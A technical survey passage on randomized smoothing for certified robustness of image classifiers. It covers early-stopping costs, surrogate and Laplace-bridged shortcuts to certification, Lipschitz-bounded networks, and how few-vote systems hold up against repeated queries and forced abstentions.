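| σ | Required radius | 200 | 1,200 | 11,200 | 131,200 | Average saving |
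|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 21.2% | 75.0% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 43 times |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 31.0% | 59.4% | 7.0% | 2.6% | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 40.2% | 7.6% | 46.2% | 6.0% | 7.6 times |
| 1.0 | 3.5 | 65.4% | 7.4% | 3.2% | 24.0% | 3.1 times |

In the first row, the 0.8% of images that reached the last stage used 45% of all the passes. In the other rows, more than 1% of images reached it, so the 99th-percentile delay is the full 131,200 passes, 31% more than CERTIFY uses per image. The average delay in those rows is still 3 to 20 times shorter than CERTIFY's.

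None of the three studies of early stopping reports how long its slowest inputs take. Chen and colleagues give total run times and Voráček gives averages, so these stage counts are the closest substitute.

The first row looks promising for a short deadline. On a 1,000-TOPS vehicle chip running at 35% of its peak, 1,200 passes through three networks would take about 84 ms. If the chip had no other work, 96% of the images would get a final answer, either a certificate or an abstention, within 100 ms. The next 3% would take 0.8 seconds and the rest about 9 seconds. At ten images a second, the chip would miss the deadline about once every 2.6 seconds.

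The number of passes rises steeply as p_A approaches the threshold. For a required radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.5, the betting method typically needs the following numbers:

| Share of passes that agree | True radius | Passes until the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | unlimited | 25 |
| 90% | 0.64 | about 75 |
| 75% | 0.34 | about 1,300 |
| 70% | 0.26 | about 74,000 |
| 69.15% | 0.25 | no limit |

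If easy inputs get fewer passes, an attacker can slow the system without changing any label. *A Panda?* (2020) describes imperceptible perturbations that slow networks designed to stop early on easy inputs. Training on attacked images, the usual defence, did not prevent the slowdown. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, lists an attack that makes early-stopping language models up to five times slower. It also lists one that perturbs inputs to make a network with an adjustable number of calculation steps take more of them.

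Neither work covers randomized smoothing, but the radius formula limits how much a perturbation can slow it down. A perturbation of length d cannot shrink the true radius by more than d. An attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 0.38 to lower an input's agreement from 90% to 70%, which raises the number of passes from 75 to 74,000. A perturbation of length 0.25 could raise it only to about 500. Inputs are therefore harder to slow down the further they are above the threshold. An attacker who can upload images to an online service doesn't need a perturbation, since any image with split votes also takes many passes.

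An operator with a deadline therefore has to cap the number of passes and decide what the system does at the cap. The system can abstain, but this lets the attacker cause abstentions instead of delays. It can return the label without a radius. With a confidence sequence, it can also return the radius supported by the votes so far, because the interval is valid whenever sampling stops.

Being able to stop early makes that radius smaller. Suppose the cap is 1,000 passes and 700 of them return the same label. At σ = 0.5, the betting method certifies a radius of about 0.17, while a single Clopper–Pearson bound with n fixed at 1,000 gives about 0.20. If a vehicle's chip has time for 1,000 passes on every frame and no other use for that time, a fixed number of passes is better. Early stopping is useful when the hardware can use the saved time for other work, as on a server that shares its GPUs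 among many requests.

Even with a well-chosen cap, each certificate takes tens to thousands of passes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still describes sampling at test time as the main limitation of randomized smoothing. *RRISE* proposes to avoid this sampling by training a second network to predict the result of the vote.

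## Can a single pass replace the sampling?

Developers can train a network to predict an input's vote shares in one pass, or estimate the shares with a formula from the base classifier's weights and derivatives. Both approaches return a radius far sooner than sampling, but there is no proof that either radius holds when an attacker has chosen the input. Another type of network certifies every input in one pass without smoothing, but its developers have to design it to be less sensitive to changes in the input, which lowers its accuracy.

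### Predicting the votes

In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) ran 100,000 noisy passes on each CIFAR-10 training image and stored the share of votes for every label. They then trained a second network, the surrogate, to predict those shares from the clean image. Collecting the votes took 180 to 190 hours, and training took 15 to 70 minutes on a V100.

Once deployed, the program still runs PREDICT with 100 noisy passes to choose a label. The surrogate then predicts the vote shares, and the program multiplies them by 100,000 and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound as if the results were real vote counts. If the surrogate's top label differs from PREDICT's, the program abstains.

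The surrogate method took 18 to 25 ms per image, depending on the size of the surrogate, while 100,000 passes took 11.5 seconds. At 0.11 ms per pass, the hundred passes for the label account for about half of the surrogate method's time.

The label keeps PREDICT's guarantee, but the radius has none. The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for random error in sampling votes. The program samples no votes for the radius, and the bound does not cover the surrogate's error. At σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the surrogate's radius was larger than the sampled one for 19% to 23% of test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. A sampled radius is slightly smaller than the true one, but only by a percent or two with 100,000 passes and split votes, so many of the surrogate's radii must be larger than the true ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate's estimates need a stronger mathematical basis.

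### How RRISE corrects the prediction

In RRISE, Park and colleagues compare the surrogate with real votes before deployment and subtract a safety margin from its predictions. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each training image, run 10,000 noisy passes and store the vote shares.
2. Copy the base classifier and retrain its last layer on the clean images, so that its outputs match the stored shares.
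3. Run the surrogate on a separate set of calibration images and note its top label and that label's predicted share, q_A. For each image, also run noisy passes and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true share of that label. The difference between q_A and this bound measures how far the surrogate may have overestimated.
4. Sort the differences and choose an offset δ that only a permitted fraction γ of them exceed. If the result is negative, set δ to zero.
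5. In service, run the surrogate once on the clean input and subtract δ from q_A. If the result is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, return no certificate.

The radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ)

With σ = 0.25, q_A = 0.9 and δ = 0.02, it is 0.29.

Park and colleagues prove that, for a new input drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images,

P(p_A ≥ q_A − δ) ≥ 1 − β − γ

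where β is the failure probability of each Clopper–Pearson bound. The argument comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting error limits on the output of any model. If the new input is one more draw from the same source, its overestimate is equally likely to fall at any position in the sorted list. It therefore exceeds δ with probability at most γ.

If the bound holds, the surrogate and the smoothed classifier also agree on the label whenever q_A − δ exceeds one half, because only one label can have a probability above one half. The operator can check this condition without running any noisy passes.

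### Accuracy and break-even

Park and colleagues tested RRISE on four sets of small images: FashionMNIST (clothing in ten categories), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and Tiny ImageNet (200 categories). They compared it with ordinary certification from 10,000 passes. Certified accuracy here is the share of images with the right label and a radius above zero. The break-even point is the number of inputs after which RRISE has used fewer passes than ordinary certification, including those used to prepare it.

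| Data | Certified accuracy, 10,000 passes | Certified accuracy, RRISE | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% | 60,012 inputs |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 50,010 inputs |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 50,009 inputs |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% | 100,022 inputs |

The largest gap is 0.84 percentage points. Each break-even point almost exactly equals the number of training images, because collecting votes for one training image takes as many passes as certifying one input. A camera that delivers ten images a second reaches 50,000 images in 83 minutes.

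Break-even comes later if the alternative is sampling that stops early. Park and colleagues put it at about 181,000 and 211,000 inputs on CIFAR-10 for two such methods. Those figures match looser settings, with about 2,800 and 2,400 passes per image. The main comparison used stricter settings that averaged 7,281 and 5,883 passes, for which the same arithmetic gives about 69,000 and 85,000 inputs.

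The preparation could probably take much less computation, since surrogates trained on votes from 500 passes per image came within 0.12 percentage points of those trained on 10,000.

The surrogate's starting weights matter more than the number of votes. Park and colleagues also calibrated a surrogate of the kind Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed, which starts from random weights. On CIFAR-100 it needed a δ of 0.98, which rules out any certificate. They blame its loss function, the error that training minimises, because noise in the votes biases it slightly. That bias shrinks as 1/n, yet the surrogate's accuracy stayed at about 18% when n rose from 500 to 10,000. Starting from the base classifier's weights reduced δ from 0.98 to 0.42. With RRISE's loss function and all layers retrained, the same change reduced δ from 0.73 to nearly zero.

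### What happens below a 25% failure rate

The accuracies above are for a bound that is allowed to fail on one input in four, whereas CERTIFY normally allows one in a thousand. Park and colleagues gave the sampling method the same allowance for a fair comparison, but a stricter limit reduces RRISE's accuracy a great deal and sampling's only a little.

Suppose that 90% of 10,000 passes agree at σ = 0.25. Lowering the failure probability from 25% to 0.1% reduces the sampled radius from 0.32 to 0.31. If RRISE's surrogate predicts the same 90% on CIFAR-10, lowering the permitted failure rate from 25% to 1% reduces its radius from 0.29 to zero.

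The offset causes this because it has to cover the surrogate's worst overestimates as the permitted failure rate falls. The table shows δ at the four rates Park and colleagues tested. The last two columns follow from their results at 1%.

| Data | δ at 25% | δ at 10% | δ at 5% | δ at 1% | Certified accuracy at 1% | Largest possible radius at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 84.8% | 0.15 |
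| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 54.9% | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0% | none |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0% | none |

The certified accuracies in this table differ from the published ones, which stay the same at every failure rate. For CIFAR-100, Park and colleagues report 33.91% even where δ is 0.76. At that value, even a completely certain surrogate has a bound of only 0.24, so no image can receive a certificate, and the certified accuracy is zero by their definition. The published column seems to count every correct label, with or without a certificate.

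They also report the share of images whose bound lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and the accuracy on those images, which allows a correction. When δ is larger than 0.25, no bound can exceed 0.75, so this group contains every certified image. On CIFAR-10 at 1%, the group holds 65.3% of the images, and the surrogate labels 84.1% of them correctly, which is 54.9% of all images.

The main comparison may have the same flaw. At the 25% failure rate, a CIFAR-100 image needs a predicted share above 66% to be certified, but the reported 33.91% may include images below that threshold. The figures for ordinary sampling also look doubtful, because certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.98% with 500 passes and 70.88% with 10,000, when it should rise as the bound tightens. The 0.84-point gap may therefore be a difference in correct labels rather than in certificates.

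Park and colleagues did not test a failure rate of 0.1%, and their 1,000 calibration images, a tenth of each test set, were too few to do so. Splitting 0.1% equally between β and γ would take at least 1,999 images. With that minimum, δ would be the largest overestimate among them, so a single image on which the surrogate is confidently wrong could make δ large enough to rule out every certificate.

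The failure rate is also an average over all inputs, including those that receive no certificate. If half of the inputs have a positive radius and all the failures are among them, an overall rate of 25% means half of the certificates are wrong. Park and colleagues state the 75% guarantee for inputs with a positive radius, but their proof establishes it only as an average over all inputs. But CERTIFY's α applies to each input separately.

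### Inputs from an attacker

CERTIFY's guarantee also covers inputs from an attacker who cannot predict the noise, but RRISE's does not, because its proof requires every input to come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

Suppose a vehicle's surrogate correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign and returns a valid radius of 0.29. An attacker then adds a perturbation of length 0.2. The smoothed classifier would still return "stop sign", but the vehicle runs only the surrogate, an ordinary network that processes the perturbed image once. If the perturbation makes the surrogate predict "speed limit" with a share of 0.99, the program subtracts a δ of 0.02 from that share and reports a certified radius of 0.47 for the wrong label.

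The proof does not rule this out. The certificate for the original photograph covers the smoothed classifier's answers to nearby images, but the surrogate's answers can differ. The certificate for the perturbed photograph relies on a calibration that did not include perturbed images.

The appendix to RRISE does not close this gap, because its proofs make the same assumption about the inputs and its experiments include no attacks on the surrogate. Park and colleagues do warn that the guarantee may fail when the inputs change, and they suggest monitoring or recalibrating the system, which could help with fog or a new camera. Recalibrating with 10,000 passes for each of 1,000 images would take about three hours at the 2019 rate for ImageNet.

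Recalibration doesn't solve the problem of attacks. An operator could add attacked images to the calibration set, but the resulting δ would cover only attacks of that kind, and the next attacker can choose another. The surrogate may have some resistance because it keeps layers that the developers trained on noisy images, but RRISE does not measure or certify this resistance. The radius is still a meaningful estimate of how stable the smoothed classifier is around unmanipulated images.

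### Replacing the noise with a formula

Laplace-bridged smoothing needs no stored votes and no surrogate network. Miao Lin and colleagues developed it in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They calculate how noise would spread through the base classifier if the network responded to it in a straight line:

1. Run the network once on the clean input and keep the features φ(x), the numbers that enter its last layer. Also compute the derivatives J, which give the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel.
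2. Approximate the features of a noisy copy as φ(x) + Jε. Because the noise ε is Gaussian, the network's scores for the K labels are then approximately Gaussian as well, and their means μ and covariances Σ follow from J and the last layer's weights. The calculation also allows for some uncertainty in those weights.
3. Convert the means and variances into a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw from this distribution is a list of K label probabilities that add up to one.
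4. Make 100,000 draws and count how often the predicted label has the highest probability.
5. Compute a Clopper–Pearson bound from this count and insert it into the usual radius formula.

The conversion in step 3 is known as the Laplace bridge. It gives the Dirichlet distribution one parameter for each label k:

a_k = (1/Σ_kk) × (1 − 2/K + (e^μ_k / K²) × Σ_l e^(−μ_l))

Here Σ_kk is the variance of label k's score, and the last term sums e^(−μ_l) over all labels l. A smaller variance produces larger parameters and draws that vary less. The formula ignores correlations between the scores of different labels.

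A draw consists of ten numbers for CIFAR-10 and does not require running the network, so 100,000 draws take little compute. Computing the derivatives takes more than "a single forward pass", because the usual method works backwards through the network at least once for every label, which means up to 1,000 times for ImageNet.

The team timed the method on a data-centre GPU (an A100) and on two small computers. The Jetson Orin Nano has a built-in GPU, while the Raspberry Pi 4 ran everything on its CPU. The last column shows how many noisy passes each device could run in the time the new method takes.

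| Device | Data | Network | 100,000 passes | Laplace-bridged | Speed-up | Passes in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | CIFAR-10 | SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494 times | 200 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | CIFAR-10 | ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267 times | 370 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33 times | 3,100 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | CIFAR-10 | SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 28 times | 3,600 |
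| A100 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 9.8 s | 0.7 s | 14 times | 7,100 |
| A100 | ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 123.5 s | 10.8 s | 11 times | 8,700 |

The 494-fold speed-up applies only to the Raspberry Pi, and the largest on the Jetson is 33-fold. Even the fastest result, 0.7 seconds, is seven times too slow for a robot that needs ten labels a second.

Ordinary certification with fewer passes would also be competitive. In 1.4 seconds, the Raspberry Pi can run about 200 noisy passes, enough to certify a radius of up to 1.8σ. In 2.8 seconds, the Jetson can run enough for about 2.8σ. These certificates would keep the full statistical guarantee, but the network would need training on noisy images to achieve them.

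### Which errors the bound covers

The Clopper–Pearson bound in step 5 accounts only for the chance that the draws from the Dirichlet distribution are unrepresentative. If that distribution is wrong, more draws give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Lin's team also proved an upper bound on how much the label probabilities that follow from the Gaussian scores can differ from those of the Dirichlet distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. To first order, the bound grows in proportion to the size of the covariances Σ. The theorem takes the Gaussian scores as given, so it covers the conversion in step 3 but not the straight-line approximation in step 2.

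The team argues that the method is accurate when the weights are nearly certain or when the label probabilities barely respond to changes in the scores. It calls these conditions "precisely the regimes that dominate robustness certification" and describes small covariances as a standard assumption in this kind of analysis.

But the straight-line approximation is reliable only for small changes, and the noise is large. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image is typically about 28 long, compared with a largest certified radius of 1.9. With noise this large, the network's response can be quite different from a prediction based on its derivatives at the clean image.

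The theorem does not provide a usable correction for step 3 either, because it contains a constant that the team does not calculate. The certified radius includes no allowance for the divergence. Even a divergence of 0.02 could matter, since it allows a label's probability to be off by as much as 0.10.

The proof also has a gap. It uses a Dirichlet distribution that matches all the means and covariances of the label probabilities, but a Dirichlet distribution has only K parameters, too few to match them in general. The algorithm also sets those parameters with a different formula.

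The team's own measurements point to a large error. They include networks trained without noise, which label noisy images badly. At σ = 0.5, these are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 noisy passes | Without noise | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 100,000 noisy passes | With noise | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
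| Laplace-bridged | Without noise | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

If the first and last rows describe the same network, they cannot both be correct about its smoothed classifier. With 100,000 passes, sampling would confirm almost every image on which the correct label has a probability above one half, and it confirmed 8.4%. The formula puts that probability above one half for 85.4% of the images, so for about three quarters of them it certifies a probability that the actual votes contradict.

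Training on noisy images raises the sampled accuracy from 8.4% to 63.4% but slightly lowers the accuracy of Laplace-bridged smoothing. The team explains that noise training brings the scores of different labels closer together, which makes the approximation less accurate and the certificates more cautious. A simpler explanation is that the formula mostly reflects how the network behaves close to the clean image, where noise training doesn't help.

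The certificates might still be valid for some classifier other than the smoothed one, but the theorem of Cohen and colleagues doesn't show that. It compares the votes of one base classifier at two nearby inputs. Laplace-bridged smoothing uses a different straight-line approximation at each input, so a high probability at one input doesn't limit the probability at a nearby one. The team did not attack its certified images, which would be a simple test because one successful perturbation within a certified radius proves that certificate wrong.

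### Networks with limited sensitivity

Instead of estimating how a smoothed classifier behaves, developers can build a network whose scores provably change slowly. A network has a Lipschitz constant of L if a perturbation of length d never moves its list of scores by more than L × d. Let z_A be the highest score and z_B the second highest. The label is then guaranteed within the radius

R = (z_A − z_B) / (√2 × L)

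The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which the perturbation both lowers the top score and raises the runner-up. If L = 1 and the two highest scores are 3.0 and 2.3, the radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49.

The program obtains this certificate from one ordinary pass and a subtraction. Apart from rounding, the guarantee is exact, has no failure probability and needs no calibration set. It also holds for an attacker's inputs and covers the label that the system returns. A ResNet-50 of this kind would take about as long as an unprotected one, well within the 15 ms limit for online image classification.

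Keeping L small is difficult. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The constant of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. Fifty layers that each stretch by up to 1.5 give an upper bound of about 640 million, and a score gap of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.00000001. The network's true constant is usually much lower, but calculating it exactly for a large network is impractical.

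Developers therefore restrict every layer during training so that it cannot stretch its input. One way is to use orthogonal matrices, which rotate the input without changing its length. The product of the constants is then 1. The program can compute the restricted weights once before deployment, so the restriction adds no delay in service.

A network that cannot amplify small differences is less accurate because it has trouble separating similar categories, and the problem grows with the number of categories. Bhardwaj and colleagues list poor scaling and strict limits on network design as weaknesses of certified defences that don't use smoothing, including Lipschitz bounds. Developers also cannot add the limit on amplification to a finished network, while smoothing works with any network that tolerates noise.

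Certified accuracies for the two approaches are easy to misread because work on Lipschitz-bounded networks usually uses a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, while work on smoothing often starts at 0.25. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured certified accuracies of 63.2% at a radius of 0.25 and 43.1% at 0.5 for ordinary smoothing with 100,000 passes. A one-pass network has to match those figures at the same radii to replace smoothing without reducing protection.

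Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks are closely related mathematically. A perturbation of length d can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most d/σ, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/σ. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p_A) by that constant gives σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the radius that CERTIFY estimates. Smoothing limits the sensitivity of any base classifier by averaging over noise, while a Lipschitz-bounded network has the limit built into its weights.

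## What protection is left when a system serves a few votes without a certificate?

A live system that skips certification can run PREDICT, which tests the vote and abstains if the lead is too small. It can also return the label with the most votes without testing it, or run the network once, on either a noisy copy or the clean input. PREDICT keeps most of the protection of an earlier certificate, but an attacker can make it abstain. The other methods always return a label, but an attack within the certified radius can change it.

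### What PREDICT inherits from a certificate

Suppose an operator certified a photograph x before deployment and obtained the label "stop sign" with radius R. After deployment, an attacker perturbs x by less than R, and the system receives the perturbed photograph x′.

1. If the certificate is valid, the smoothed classifier returns "stop sign" for every input within R of x, including x′.
2. With probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either returns the smoothed classifier's label for x′ or abstains.
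3. The system therefore returns "stop sign" or nothing, with probability at least 1 − α per call.

The system never has to compute R in service, so a certificate from 100,000 passes can protect answers from 100 passes or even eleven.

The certificate's own failure probability adds to PREDICT's, so with α = 0.001 for both procedures, the chance of a different label on any one call is at most 0.002. PREDICT draws fresh noise each time, so an error on one call may not recur on the next, but a false certificate stays false and can affect every later call on that photograph.

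The argument also requires that both procedures use the same base classifier and noise level, and that the attacker cannot predict the noise. Published results don't always use the same noise level. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a paper on altering images in advance so that later attacks fail, reports ImageNet attack results for a majority of 50 votes at σ = 0.25, but its certified radii come from 100,000 votes at σ = 1.0. The different noise levels make these two different smoothed classifiers, so the certificates do not cover the 50-vote system.

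If nobody certified the original input, as with every new frame from a vehicle camera, R is unknown and may be close to zero. PREDICT still returns the smoothed classifier's label for the received frame or abstains, but an attacker may already have changed that label.

### What a plain majority loses

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) point out in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* that a live system may give two different answers for the same image because it can only estimate the smoothed classifier. Unlike a plain majority vote, PREDICT limits the resulting errors by abstaining.

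Suppose a noisy pass can return only two labels, and it returns the first with probability p_A = 0.6. The ideal smoothed classifier always returns the first label. A single noisy pass returns the other label 40% of the time, a majority of 11 votes does so about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes about 2% of the time. PREDICT with 100 votes returns the other label in fewer than one in a million calls, but it abstains in 91% of calls.

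An attack can push an easy image into this range. The next table uses the earlier example (p_A = 0.9, σ = 0.5, radius 0.64) with the worst base classifier that the theorem allows. "Wrong" means any label other than the original one.

| Length of attack | Passes that keep the label | One noisy pass wrong | Majority of 11 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong | PREDICT (n = 100) wrong | PREDICT (n = 100) abstains |
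|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.03% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 25% | 3% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% | 22% | 1.2% | almost 0 | 87% |
| 0.6 | 53% | 47% | 41% | 26% | 0.003% | 99.6% |

All these attacks are shorter than the certified radius, and the certificate is correct in every row. But when an attack is almost as long as the radius, the original label's share of the passes falls towards one half, so a plain majority vote over a few passes is barely better than a coin toss.

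An operator who can't accept abstentions can get a guarantee for a plain majority by settling for a smaller radius. The original label keeps a share of at least q of the passes for every perturbation shorter than

r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q))

With q = 0.75, this distance is 0.30 in the example. Within that distance, a majority vote over 33 samples returns a wrong label less than once in 1,000 calls, and it always returns a label. The operator needs a lower bound on p_A to calculate r, so this protection also depends on an earlier certificate.

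A single noisy pass keeps a weaker form of this protection, but a single pass on the clean input has none. The theorem concerns votes on noisy copies, so a certificate for the smoothed classifier does not apply to the clean pass. The noisy copies are far from the clean image. At σ = 0.25, a typical noisy copy of an ImageNet photograph lies at a distance of about 97 from the original. Cohen and colleagues note that natural images and their noisy versions have virtually no overlap at moderately high noise levels. A network can therefore label nearly all the noisy copies correctly and still mislabel the clean image, or change that image's label after a tiny perturbation.

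### An attacker who tries again

At α = 0.001 and 30 frames a second, PREDICT may return up to one wrong label every 33 seconds on the worst inputs. With only two labels, the rate is at most half that, because a lopsided vote is at least as likely to favour the right label as the wrong one. For n = 100 and an almost even split between the two labels, about 0.044% of frames get a wrong label, or one every 76 seconds.

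On such an input, PREDICT abstains on 99.9% of calls, and about half of the labels it returns are wrong. α limits the share of all calls that return a wrong label, which can be far smaller than the share of returned labels that are wrong.

A vehicle can tolerate an isolated wrong label by waiting until several frames agree, but a filter that checks uploaded pictures can't tolerate one, because an attacker needs to get only one picture through.

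An attacker only has to resubmit the same picture and read the label until the system gets it wrong. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. If each answer is correct with probability p, then N answers in a row are all correct with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.99, the chance that a hundred answers are all correct is 37%.

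Lucas and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy passes on each CIFAR-10 test image. They shuffled the votes into groups of n, took each group's most common label as one answer, and calculated how often an image would stay correctly classified when submitted repeatedly. For comparison, they built a deterministic version that adds the same noise patterns on every call. Repetition alone, without any adversarial perturbation, pushed the randomized version's accuracy below the deterministic version's at every group size, including n = 100.

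Their test used a plain majority vote without abstention. For the 60 to 40 split above, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting a wrong label after three tries against 11 votes, or after 33 tries against 101 votes. Against PREDICT with n = 100, the attacker needs about 1,600 tries for the same chance on an evenly split input. Repeated tries are impractical well inside the radius. If 75% of the passes keep the original label, PREDICT returns a different one with probability below 10⁻¹⁶ per call.

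A lower α also helps. At one in a million, PREDICT needs 75 of 100 votes instead of 67, so it abstains more often.

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness wherever possible. With fixed noise, an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image, though Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate is void once the attacker knows the noise patterns. They tested fixed and random noise against projected gradient descent, an attack that adjusts the image step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error. With about five or more noisy copies, both resisted equally well. This result covers one attack on one dataset and does not restore the lost guarantee.

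A service could instead derive the noise from a secret key and the picture. Identical uploads would then get identical answers, and the attacker would not know the noise. But the attacker could get fresh noise, and so another try, by changing one pixel by a single brightness step. The service would therefore still have to limit how many similar pictures one user can submit.

### Forcing the system to abstain

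PREDICT's guarantee counts an abstention as a success, so an attacker can try to cause abstentions without violating it. Cohen and colleagues warn that a perturbation slightly shorter than the true radius can leave just over half of the votes on the original label and just under half on a rival. PREDICT then abstains on most calls, even though the smoothed classifier's label has not changed.

With few passes, the attacker doesn't have to get close to the radius. In the worst case, an attack that falls short of the true radius by the following distance already makes PREDICT abstain on half of its calls:

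| Passes (n) | Distance short of the true radius | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.55σ | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.42σ | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.13σ | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.04σ | 0.02 |

For the image with a radius of 0.64, eleven votes are too few even without an attack, because they agree only 31% of the time. With 100 votes, an attack of length 0.43 is enough to halve the number of answers.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a clear lead. With q = 0.77, the formula for r above gives a radius of 0.27 for the same image, and PREDICT with 100 votes then answers at least 99% of calls under any shorter attack. An operator could certify both the radius within which the label is safe and the smaller radius within which the system will keep answering.

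A steadier base classifier also reduces abstentions. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman and colleagues (2019) trained networks on images attacked to fool the smoothed classifier. During certification on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, the best of these networks for a radius of 0.25 abstained on 1.7% of images, compared with 8.0% for the best network from ordinary noise training.

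When PREDICT abstains, a vehicle can briefly keep the last label, since each new frame is sampled with fresh noise and may produce an answer. For the example image, an attack of length 0.5 makes PREDICT abstain on 87% of calls. At ten frames a second, an answer arrives about every 0.75 seconds on average. At length 0.6, the average gap grows to about 26 seconds, which is too long to rely on an old label in traffic. The vehicle then has to use another sensor or a map, or slow down. If it brakes for every missing label, an attacker can use the perturbation to stop it.

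An online service can run 1,000 passes when 100 are too few to decide, as long as the two tests split α between them. In the example, this removes nearly all abstentions at length 0.5, but about nine in ten remain at length 0.6. The service can also reject the request or send it to a person, but an attacker can fill the review queue by submitting many images on which the system abstains.

Returning the plain majority, or the label from an ordinary network, is riskier because an attacker can force an abstention and then only has to fool the fallback.

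An attacker can also learn from an abstention that the image is close to a boundary. A certified radius reveals more, and *Position* recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A service that returns only labels at least keeps the radius private.

### How few-vote systems have held up under attack

The bounds above assume the worst possible base classifier, so real networks may do better. But the accuracy measured in an experiment is only an upper limit, since a stronger attack might lower it.

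Salman and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues with full access to the network. At each of its 20 steps, their attack averages over several noisy copies of the input to find a direction that works against the vote as a whole. With one copy per step, it was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. It grew stronger with more copies up to 128, but did not noticeably improve after that. The system's accuracy under attack rose with the number of votes in PREDICT. Salman and colleagues attribute this to fewer abstentions, which they counted as errors. Part of the accuracy lost with few votes therefore comes from missing answers, which are less dangerous than wrong ones if the system has a safe fallback.

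*Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, 2019) tests voting without certificates, using between one and 512 votes on networks already trained to resist attacks. Some of those networks also add random noise to their weights on every pass. The table shows results for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. The attacker had full access to the network, used a seven-step attack and could change every pixel value by up to eight brightness levels.

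| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images, no noise | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| Noise in the weights, no voting | 78.5% | 48.8% |
| 512 votes, noise in the weights only | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| 512 votes, noise in the weights and the image | 81.4% | 55.9% |
| 512 votes, training against a 56-step attack | 78.1% | 60.1% |

If the underlying networks are comparable, voting over the weight noise alone adds four points under attack, and adding noise to the image adds another three. The rest of the improvement over the first row comes from training, which adds no computation at serving time.

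Even a few votes can improve accuracy under attack. Against NAttack, which searches for a perturbation without access to the network's internals, accuracy rose from 47.2% with one vote to 50.3% with four and 50.8% with eight. For a second network, the same numbers of votes gave 48.8%, 51.0% and 51.6%. A network without noise or voting had 33.1% accuracy under the same attack. A vehicle that has time for only four passes could therefore get most of the improvement from eight, although neither number is enough for PREDICT to return a class at α = 0.001.

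Nemcovsky and colleagues also tried averaging the network's probabilities instead of counting labels, but counting labels did slightly better. They suspect that attackers make better use of the extra information in the probabilities than the defender does.

The attacks' perturbations could have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. At σ = 0.5, certifying that radius takes about 27,000 unanimous passes. Voting can therefore help against perturbations far larger than a few votes could certify. But the attacks used only seven steps, and an attack that averages over more noisy copies might lower the measured accuracies.

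Maho and colleagues found the opposite effect of n, because their attackers could see only labels. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images using RayS, SurFree and HopSkipJump, with up to 2,000 queries per image. The system returned a plain majority vote. For all three methods, successful perturbations were longer on average when the system used fewer votes.

The attacks rely on binary search to find the boundary between two labels. The attacker takes one image with the original label and one with a different label, tests the midpoint, and repeats the test on the half that contains the boundary. With few votes, the answers near the boundary are partly random, so the search ends in the wrong place. HopSkipJump was affected most because it estimates the slope of the boundary from that point, and it sometimes crashed. RayS depends less on the search and was less affected.

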